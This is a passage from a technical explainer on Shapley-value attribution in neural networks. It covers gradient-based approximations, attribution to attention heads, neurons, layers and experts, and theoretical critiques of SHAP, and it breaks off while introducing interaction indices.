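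Integrated gradients is the *Aumann–Shapley value*, which economists developed in the 1970s for games with a continuum of tiny players. If each input is cut into thousands of small pieces and the pieces are added in random order, nearly the same fraction of every input will be present at any moment, so the process follows the straight line from the reference to the actual input. Each piece is credited with the change in the output when it is added, and each input's attribution is the sum over its pieces.

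The Shapley value also averages over a number from 0 to 1, the probability $p$ of keeping each of the other inputs. At $p = 1/2$, about half the other inputs have their actual values and the rest have their reference values, whereas at $\alpha = 1/2$ every input is halfway between its actual and reference values. For text, halfway means half of a word's embedding, which usually isn't any word's embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the mixtures used for Shapley values cause errors because they don't resemble the training data, but the same concern applies to these halfway inputs.

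Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric inputs alike. The Shapley value averages over many paths, each of which switches one input at a time from its reference value to its actual value. In the earlier minimum example, with input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients is awkward when the inputs are almost equal, because a tiny change that reverses which one is smaller moves all the credit from one to the other.

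*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists several other sets of axioms that only the Aumann–Shapley value satisfies. Both methods have uniqueness proofs, so we can't use such proofs to choose between them.

### Expected gradients

*Expected gradients* averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives the formula as

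$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\, \alpha}\left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \right],$$

where $x'$ is a random reference and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With only one possible reference, this is integrated gradients. The SHAP library implements it as GradientExplainer, and many papers call it GradientSHAP. Despite that name, it estimates averaged Aumann–Shapley values, so more samples do not bring it closer to the ordinary Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates.

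Each sample in expected gradients uses a new reference and a new point on the line between that reference and the input, so a few hundred gradients can cover a few hundred references. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced the method for use during training, to penalise a network for relying on the wrong inputs. Running integrated gradients at every training step would be too slow, but expected gradients can use as few as one sample per step because the errors average out over many steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that a single sample gave worse attributions than a full axiomatic method and made the training penalty less effective. Explaining a single prediction requires many samples because there are no later steps to average over.

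### When the results equal the Shapley values

The table compares the methods on small functions. The reference is (0, 0) except where noted.

| Function | Input | Rescale rule | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| $\max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | (1, 1) | 4/3, 2/3 | 4/3, 2/3 | 3/2, 1/2 |
| The same, with reference (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
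| $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ | (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $\max(0, \max(0, x_1 - 1) - x_2)$ | (3, 1) | 2, −1 | 3/2, −1/2 | 3/2, −1/2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) | No rule | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ | (1, 1) | No rule | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

All three agree if the network is linear, if only one input differs from the reference, or if the network is a sum of separate functions of single inputs. They also agree if no rectifier switches between on and off across all mixtures of the input and the reference, because the network is then linear over that region.

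Integrated gradients also equals the Shapley values for any sum of products in which no input is multiplied by itself. The three-word document's score, $2a + c + 4ab$, is such a sum. The gradient for a is $2 + 4\alpha$ along the line, which averages 4, the Shapley value of a. In the last row of the table, one input is squared. Neither input has any effect without the other, so their Shapley values are equal, but integrated gradients attributes more to the squared one.

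In text models, these methods assign an attribution to each number in a word's embedding, and users sum these to get the word's total. For integrated gradients, that total is the same as if the word had been treated as a single player. Shapley values lack this property, because if the output includes a bonus only when every number in two words' embeddings is present, the word with the longer embedding would receive more credit. DeepSHAP's total for a word can therefore differ from the word's Shapley value even if it computes the exact Shapley value of every number.

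### Measured error

Ancona and colleagues tested how closely the fast methods match Shapley values on three small networks. The first predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to compute exact values with 262,144 runs of the network per patient. The other two classify 200-letter DNA sequences and 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For these, they estimated the Shapley values by sampling random feature orders, which took six million runs and about four hours for 50 digit images.

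The paper that introduced Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) compares it with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and occlusion. For each input and coalition size, DASP estimates the network's average output over random coalitions of that size, once with the input present and once without. It does this by passing a mean and a variance through each layer instead of a single activation. The input's attribution is the difference between the two estimates, averaged over coalition sizes.

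DASP approximated the Shapley values more closely than the other fast methods on all three networks, in both size and ranking. KernelSHAP and sampling random orders needed far more runs to match DASP, but they overtake it with enough runs because its error does not shrink to zero. On the DNA network, the most accurate backpropagation method combined RevealCancel with the rescale rule, as Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended. On the digit network, KernelSHAP did worse than sampling random orders, perhaps because a linear model fits that network's scores poorly.

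These results confirm that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are coarse approximations to Shapley values, even on simple networks. They don't measure the error for a modern language model. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of algorithms that DASP supports fewer kinds of layer than DeepSHAP.

### Speed

Speed is the main reason to accept the error. The table shows the work needed to explain one score for a 200-word document. A gradient call consists of one forward and one backward pass and typically takes about as long as three forward passes.

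| Method | One reference | 100 references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1 gradient call, plus a run on the reference | 100 gradient calls, plus 100 runs |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 gradient calls | 5,000 gradient calls |
| Expected gradients, 500 samples | – | 500 gradient calls |
| KernelSHAP, library default | 2,448 runs | 244,800 runs |

In a 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues explained a digit classifier in which a neural network fed its features into boosted trees. DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast as KernelSHAP, the fastest model-agnostic method they tried. When they explained a mortality model's error instead of its prediction, DeepSHAP was about a hundred times as fast as KernelSHAP and LIME. These ratios depend on the number of samples, which was 100,000 for each model-agnostic method in the digit test.

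Chen and colleagues suggest DeepSHAP mainly for debugging and for finding leads to investigate further. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend running an axiomatic method to completion or using an interpretable model.

### Attention, products and normalisation

DeepLIFT's basic rules cover weighted sums and functions with one input. A *transformer*, the network behind most current language models, also contains other operations. Its *attention* layers update each word's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the other words. The weights also depend on the words, so attention multiplies two quantities that both change between the reference and the input.

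For a product $uv$ with reference values $u^0$ and $v^0$, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_u = (u - u^0)\,\frac{v + v^0}{2}, \qquad \phi_v = (v - v^0)\,\frac{u + u^0}{2}.$$

Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.5 on the reference to 0.8 on the input, while the number it multiplies rises from 1 to 5. Their product rises from 0.5 to 4, leaving a difference of 3.5 to divide between the two.

| Treatment of the product | Credit to the weight | Credit to the number | Total |
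|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient times difference | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Attention weight held constant | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Software that falls back on plain gradients for products therefore assigns too much credit here, and the excess can grow over many layers. The softmax that produces the attention weights is also difficult to handle, because each weight depends on the scores of all the words. One can split the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, but DeepLIFT's results then depend on the split chosen.

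*Layer normalisation* subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1), so scaling the vector has no effect. Multiplying each entry by its gradient and adding up the results therefore gives zero, whatever the output. Integrated gradients can have the same problem with a reference of zeros. If the network normalises the embeddings before adding anything to them, nearly all the change in the output happens very near the reference on the line to the input, and evenly spaced points miss it. Comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(x')$ reveals the error.

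Most of the rules designed for transformers come from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), an older relative of DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022) holds the attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalization constant during the backward pass. This makes attention and layer normalization linear, so credit is no longer created or lost in them, but words receive no credit for their influence on where the network attends. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) keeps that influence by splitting the credit for each product equally between its two factors. The equal split matches the product's Shapley values if both reference values are zero. AttnLRP's rules were more faithful than earlier ones in tests on several language and vision transformers.

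Transformers receive information about each word's position as well as the word itself. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish et al., 2025) found that earlier rules still discarded the credit that reached the position information, so the words' attributions fell short of the total. Keeping that credit improved results on models including Llama 3. DeepSHAP avoids this loss if the network adds position vectors to the embeddings and the reference has the same positions, because the input and reference then do not differ in position.

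Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to produce attributions instead of writing rules for each layer. Their method, *DeepFaith*, learns from examples produced by existing methods such as DeepLIFT and occlusion. It had the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks, according to ten measures. However, they had used the same measures to select its training examples, which gave it an advantage over the methods it was compared with.

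All these transformer results come from faithfulness tests, most of which remove inputs and record how the output changes. These tests do not measure the distance from exact Shapley values, so a rule can do well on them without approximating SHAP well. For a short text, one can measure that distance directly by treating ten phrases as players, computing their exact Shapley values with the same reference, and comparing each value with the phrase's total from the faster method.

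## Can a prediction be attributed to neurons and attention heads?

The Shapley formula works for any set of players, so the players can be parts of the network instead of parts of the input. A coalition is then a set of units left running while the others are switched off. The units may be neurons, the filters of an image network (each detects one pattern across the whole image), the attention heads of a transformer (the parallel attention operations within a layer) or entire layers. The value can still be one output for one input, but it is often the network's accuracy on a dataset, in which case the shares describe how the network performs a task in general.

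Researchers switch off a unit without retraining the network by replacing its output with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. This *replacement activation* has the same role as a reference input. The sampling estimators still work, but they are no longer model-agnostic, because the user must be able to change activations inside the network.

### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) computed Shapley values for 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. The value of a coalition of filters was the network's accuracy on a batch of photographs with all the other filters switched off. They replaced the output of a switched-off filter with its average over validation images, so later layers still received a signal of the usual average size. Treating one layer's neurons as inputs to the rest of the network would have been simpler but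 would have missed interactions between layers.

Going through the filters in one random order takes over 17,000 evaluations, each on a batch of images. Ghorbani and Zou reduced this number in two ways. The first, *early truncation*, starts with the full network and switches off filters in random order. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the network is so damaged that losing another filter changes almost nothing, so they record zero for the remaining filters and start a new order. This reduced the number of evaluations nearly tenfold.

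The second is a *multi-armed bandit* procedure, which aims to find the 100 filters with the highest values without measuring all 17,216 precisely. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter and continues sampling only those whose interval contains the current 100th-highest value, since the rest are clearly above or below it. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the slower estimate.

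These shortcuts make the shares add up only approximately to the network's accuracy. Truncation discards the credit for accuracy below the threshold, and the bandit averages each filter's contribution over a different set of orders.

Removing a few of the top filters had a large effect:

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest Shapley values | 38% |
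| 20 with the highest Shapley values | 8% |
| 30 with the highest Shapley values | Chance level |
| 20 at random | No change |

With *neuron conductance*, which extends integrated gradients to neurons, about twice as many filters had to be removed to bring accuracy down to chance. The top 20 filters do not necessarily hold 66 of the 74 points of credit, because a network can have several groups of filters that it cannot do without. Removing any one group destroys nearly all the network's accuracy, but the groups must share the same 74 points.

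A unit with a negative Shapley value lowers the network's performance on average. Ghorbani and Zou computed how much each filter in a gender classifier contributed to its accuracy on a benchmark of faces balanced by gender and race. Zeroing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%.

They also looked for the filters that make Inception-v3 vulnerable to images altered to fool it. Here the quantity divided among the filters was the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on normal images. Removing the top 16 filters cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack. The filters' Shapley values for this quantity had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for ordinary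 accuracy, so a filter's importance depends heavily on which behaviour one measures.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose a language model has two attention heads that can each copy the right name into an answer. The score is 1 if at least one head is running and 0 if neither is. As in the earlier "1 OR 1" example, removing either head alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each head zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. An engineer who relied on leave-one-out and deleted both heads would reduce the score to 0.

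*Activation patching* is a common way to locate the units responsible for a behaviour. It uses two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with a different name. *Denoising* copies a unit's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, which tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the unit is necessary. Noising is therefore leave-one-out with the corrupted activation as the replacement. The two directions are not symmetric (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

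Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the ways units combine as logic gates. For two heads, with a score of 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, the effects of patching each head are:

| How the heads combine | Noising | Denoising | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AND: both are needed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
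| ADDER: each adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the replacement is the corrupted activation, the Shapley value here is the average of the two patching effects:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of denoising and the second is the effect of noising. With $d$ units, each has a weight of only $1/d$. The remaining weight is on cases where some of the other units are clean and some are corrupted, which patching one unit at a time never tests.

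Those mixtures can matter when, for example, a third head, C, must also be running for the name to reach the answer. The score is then 1 only with C and at least one of A and B. Noising A has no effect because B is still clean, and denoising A has no effect because C is still corrupted. Both directions therefore miss A and, for the same reason, B. The Shapley values are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

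However, the Shapley value is 1/2 in every row of the table, so it cannot distinguish a backup from an essential partner. Patching in both directions can distinguish them, and Chen and colleagues combine the two directions for this purpose. They point out that most methods for finding *circuits*, the sets of connected units that carry out a task, rely on noising and so miss some backups.

Another way to tell the cases apart is to compute the interaction $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$, which is −1 for OR, 1 for AND and 0 for ADDER. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, use the same combination of scores to look for cooperating neurons in models that rank documents. (Their printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would make redundant pairs look cooperative.)

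Redundancy is also a problem when using Shapley values to decide what to delete. If ten heads can each do the same essential job, each gets a value of only 1/10, and deleting every head with a value below 0.2 removes all ten.

### Attention heads in language models

Multilingual models can perform worse in one language because of what they have learned from others. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, tested whether particular attention heads cause this interference. They trained XLM-R, a model with 144 heads, on two tasks in English only. For each target language, they estimated each head's Shapley value from the model's accuracy on 512 examples, replacing a head's output with zero when it was left out. They then removed the heads whose Shapley values were negative with high confidence.

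On the first task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, removing four to nine heads raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 points across 15 languages. Removing the same number of heads chosen by a gradient-based score raised it by about 0.4 points, and removing random heads usually lowered it. The gradient score measures how sensitive the model is to a head, but not whether the head helps or hurts.

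The second task was labelling parts of speech. Accuracy improved in six of 13 languages, and the other seven had no heads to remove. The largest gain was in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so identifying the right heads accounts for only part of that gain.

These are not quite Shapley values, because Held and Yang stopped each random order once fewer than half the heads remained. Averaged over the removals that were made, two redundant heads would receive about 1/4 each and two heads that work only as a pair about 3/4 each, instead of 1/2. This moves the results towards leave-one-out, which suits someone who plans to remove only a few heads. Even with this shortcut and a bandit procedure, the method needed about 100 times as much computation as the gradient score and took several days on one GPU.

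Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B, treating the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers as players and accuracy on history questions as the value. They used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep. The pruned models were more accurate than those whose heads were chosen with an additive model or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in deeper layers.

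Modelling interactions may be unnecessary if the aim is only to find a few important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used an additive model to search all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B for those used in mathematics. With 300 evaluations, this method did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. ProxySPEX used ten times as many evaluations in its original experiments, so this result doesn't show how the two methods would compare with more computation.

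### Layers, experts and learned features

Treating entire layers as players makes the game smaller, but calculating exact values for 32 layers still takes over four billion evaluations. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number as $32 \times 2^{32}$, though $2^{32}$ are enough because the same scores can be used to calculate every layer's value.

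Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, trained a small network to predict how well a language model performs with any set of layers removed, and used its predictions to estimate the layers' Shapley values. In their example, layers 10 and 27 are the least important individually, but removing layers 10 and 11 does slightly less damage than removing layers 10 and 27. A Shapley ranking can also miss the best pair, since it gives only one number per layer.

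They measured damage by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With nine layers removed from Llama 3 8B, their method left the model with a perplexity of 45 on one standard text collection, compared with 64 for SLEB, which removes layers one after another. With 12 layers removed, SLEB did better, at 127 compared with 305 for their method.

Some language models divide a layer into *experts*, sub-networks of which only a few process each word. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B from 1,000 random orderings of the experts, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. One first-layer expert stood out on every task. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. On school mathematics problems,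 removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic hurt performance about as much as removing one top expert.

Changing the value function takes much less computation. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores experts by how often the model selects each combination of them, which needs no runs with experts missing. Zhang states that these scores are not exact Shapley values. They also don't measure an expert's effect on the output. The scores in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) come from the entropy of attention patterns and don't measure effects on the output either.

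The players can also be features learned by a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of features that are often easier to interpret than neurons. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed random subsets of the 16 most active features at one layer and word position and measured how three language models responded. Across 18 combinations of model and task, ranking new subsets by summing individual feature effects gave an average correlation of 0.978 with the true order. Including the effects of feature pairs raised this to 0.996.

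When effects are this close to additive, leave-one-out, patching and Shapley values nearly agree if they use the same replacement, so the method that needs the least compute is good enough. But how close to additive the effects are depends on the choice of players. Ma and colleagues also divided the same activations along randomly rotated directions. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, individual effects along these directions left 12% of the variation unexplained, compared with 2% for the learned features. Interactions also mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer answers to difficult exam questions, where including pairs raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

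### Replacement activations and what a unit computes

If a head adds the same vector to every input and later layers rely on it, replacing its output with zero could ruin the model's predictions, so the head would receive a large share of the credit. Replacing its output with its average would change nothing, so its share would be zero. A head that detects that a question is about capital cities can also receive a share of zero, even though the model needs it to answer. If the clean prompt asks about France and the corrupted one about Italy, the head's activation may be the same in both, and swapping one for the other then has no effect.

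*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that different ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some of them make the model behave abnormally. Shapley coalitions carry a similar risk because they may switch off half the network at once.

The choice of score can also create interactions. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the correct answer's lead over its rival, and the lead is −1.5 without them. The heads are an ADDER if the score is the lead, but an AND if the score is whether the model answers correctly, because it needs both heads to do so. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends including a continuous score, such as the difference between the two answers' scores before the softmax.

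*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) combines patching with Shapley values on a small scale. It divides a head's effect among three inputs, the *queries*, *keys* and *values*. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values are what it copies from there. To remove an input, the method replaces its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. Three inputs form only eight coalitions, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly.

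Even exact values do not explain how a unit produces its effect. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this about their experts, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) makes the same criticism of most methods for finding circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that explaining a behaviour requires tracing how components affect one another across layers.

A head's Shapley value does not explain why the head helps or hurts a prediction. Held and Yang found a head in layer six with a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. To find out why, they examined where it attended, and in one Swahili example it linked the endings of two forms of the verb "to live". They suspect that the head detects an uncommon Swahili pattern and adds noise in other languages, but they did not test this systematically.

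## What do the Shapley axioms guarantee, and what do they leave open?

For a given set of players and a given value function, only one way of dividing the output satisfies the axioms, and the shares add up to the total being divided. Deng and colleagues cite this uniqueness as strong theoretical support for the claim that Shapley values are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network computes.

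However, the axioms only describe how to split a total. People use the split to choose which input to change and to judge which inputs a decision depends on and which features matter most in general, but none of the axioms covers these uses.

### What additivity contributes

Kumar et al. (2020) question the additivity axiom in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Without it, other rules satisfy the remaining axioms. One such rule gives null players nothing and splits the total equally among everyone else. In the three-word document that scores $2a + c + 4ab$, each word would receive 7/3, although c never adds more than 1. Additivity rules this out, but it is a condition on the sum of two games, and someone explaining a single network usually has no second game to add.

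The axiom has a clear meaning when the model is a sum of parts. In a linear model with independent inputs, it leads to the natural attribution for each input, which is the input's coefficient times its distance from its average. Kumar and colleagues argue that the axiom loses this appeal when the model is not a sum. In their example, the model multiplies independent inputs that all average zero. If the inputs are 10, 0.1 and 2, the output is 2 and each input receives 2/3, even though the inputs differ in size.

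Equal shares can be defended as correct here because the expected output is 0 until all three inputs are known, but they don't help you choose which input to change. Adding 1 to the first input raises the output by 0.2, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 20.

### Values read as advice

Kumar and colleagues also show that a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the model's output. Suppose a model scores people by $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0 and a person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ for that person is 2. Raising $x$ further would lower the score, because 2 is the maximum.

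The usual reply is that the value explains only why the score is $f(x)$ and not the average. Having $x = 1$ instead of a random value is indeed worth 2 points. Kumar and colleagues object that the average may not be the outcome of any real case, so it may not be what anyone expected. Using a real case as the reference solves that problem. But with several inputs, the effect of changing just one to its reference value is still only one of the many contributions that the Shapley value averages.

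They also argue that splitting credit conflicts with how people explain things. In their example, a beetle grows long wings if it is kept at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation is necessary on its own. But the Shapley value also ranks the temperature first, which weakens the objection. If the beetle has both mutations, the game has the same form as the earlier one with three attention heads, so the temperature receives 2/3 and each mutation 1/6.

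### Why attributions can fail to predict the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about such misreadings. They cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' relative survival. Their theorem shows that this inference is unsafe for any attribution method with two properties:

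- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the reference inputs. This is the efficiency axiom.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

Marginal SHAP values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild conditions. (The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP values, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.)

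The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function.

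Now suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls with it, and sees only the attribution. *Specificity* and *sensitivity* are the user's chances of recognising the first and the second behaviour, each measured on the model where the user does worst. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

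The proof constructs two models with different behaviour and the same attribution. Take one input with a present value of 0 and a single reference of 2, and join the points in this table with straight lines:

| Value of the input | −1 | 0 (present) | 1 | 2 (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

By completeness, the attribution is the output at 0 minus the output at 2, which is 0 for both models. But a small increase in the input from 0 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Changing the output at 2 to −3 in both models would make both attributions 3 without changing how the models behave near 0. With more inputs, linearity lets one repeat the construction for each input separately and add the results, so the counterexamples contain no interactions.

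The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. For a simple family of random polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing an input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image test was hard for SHAP because it measured the effect of changing single pixels, while the SHAP estimates came from masking groups of pixels.

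The theorem leaves several uses of attribution unaffected. Shapley values still divide the difference between the output and its average among the inputs, which is their purpose. In linear models, attributions still identify the direction of change correctly. In any smooth model, the gradient is reliable for a small enough change, because it isn't a complete method and doesn't depend on distant reference inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs with only a few possible values, such as words that are either present or absent. Even for these, Shapley values don't show the effect of removing an input, as the earlier pairs of attention heads demonstrated.

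To find out what a change would do, a user can make the change and run the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether moving one input by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By the formula in Bilodeau and colleagues, five random trials detect such an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. For ten inputs that may all change together, they put the number of trials at roughly 20,000, so this method works best for questions about a few inputs.

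### How simple a model must be

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study when an explanation restricts the model's predictions on other inputs. They call an explanation *informative* if, for a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the explained prediction alone would have allowed. Marginal SHAP values are informative for decision trees with a fixed maximum depth but not for trees of unlimited depth.

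Depth matters because the SHAP values at $x$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x$. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a finite sample without changing its SHAP values at $x$, by using tiny leaves that contain no points sharing a coordinate with $x$, but a shallow tree has too few leaves to do this.

The result holds even for sums of deep one-input trees, where SHAP recovers exactly what each part contributes at $x$. The explanation is then correct about $x$ and tells the user nothing about any other applicant, because each tree may jump right next to the present value. The standard is also a low one, since ruling out a single pattern is enough to count as informative. (People can also deliberately build models that mislead explainers which query them on perturbed inputs.)

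### Irrelevant inputs with larger values than relevant ones

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues judge attributions by a standard from logic. A set of inputs is *sufficient* if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if it lost any member. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two yes-or-no inputs in which SHAP gets relevance backwards:

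| | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 = 0$ | 3/2 | −1/2 |

Suppose a model outputs 1 at $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 1)$. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees this output whatever the value of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the average output is 3/4 with neither input known, 1 with only $x_1$ known, 5/4 with only $x_2$ known, and 1 with both known. Learning $x_1$ first raises the average by 1/4, and learning it second lowers the average by 1/4. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the mean of these two changes, which is 0, while the irrelevant input $x_2$ receives 1/4.

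*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, not just in small tables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant input can even have the largest value. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model with the same fault. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to parts of the input space that have no bearing on the prediction. In the table above, that part is the bottom row. If both its entries were 0, $x_1$ would receive 1/2 and $x_2$ would receive 0, even though the top row would be the same.

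The critics have changed their minds about the cause. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called using Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem only to the value function, which averages the model's outputs, and keeps Shapley's formula. The replacement value function gives a coalition the value 1 if fixing its members guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A numerical prediction counts as guaranteed if the output is certain to stay within a chosen tolerance. In the example, $x_1$ then receives 1 and $x_2$ receives 0.

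With this value function, an input's score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. Fixing more inputs can never undo a guarantee, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions can't cancel. Contributions can cancel in ordinary SHAP values, so an input that influences the prediction can still score zero, as these examples show. The null-player axiom doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that an input with no influence score zero.

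The corrected scores also have drawbacks. They are never negative, so they can't show whether an input raised or lowered the output. For a complex model, checking the guarantee over all possible inputs would take too long. Létoffé and colleagues' nuSHAP software therefore looks for counterexamples in a sample, such as the training data, and a set of inputs may pass only because the sample is too small to contain a counterexample.

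They compared the top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data and about zero for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The two methods clearly measure different things, but low overlap doesn't show which is more useful. Létoffé and colleagues go further and call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their constructions prove that reversals can happen, but not that they are common in trained networks. *A Refutation* lists the distribution of such functions as a question for future research.

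### What one number per input hides

In that example, one number per input isn't enough to show what $x_1$ does. Nor is one number per word enough for the three-word document. A ranker that scores the document as $4a + 2b + c$ produces the same Shapley values as one that scores it as $2a + c + 4ab$, but removing the word $a$ lowers the score by 4 points with the first ranker and 6 with the second.

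*Interaction indices* extend attribution to groups of players. For a pair, the starting point is the interaction computed earlier for two attention heads, now with a coalition $S$ of other players already present:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The *Shapley interaction index* averages this over coalitions, again giving each coalition size the same total weight:

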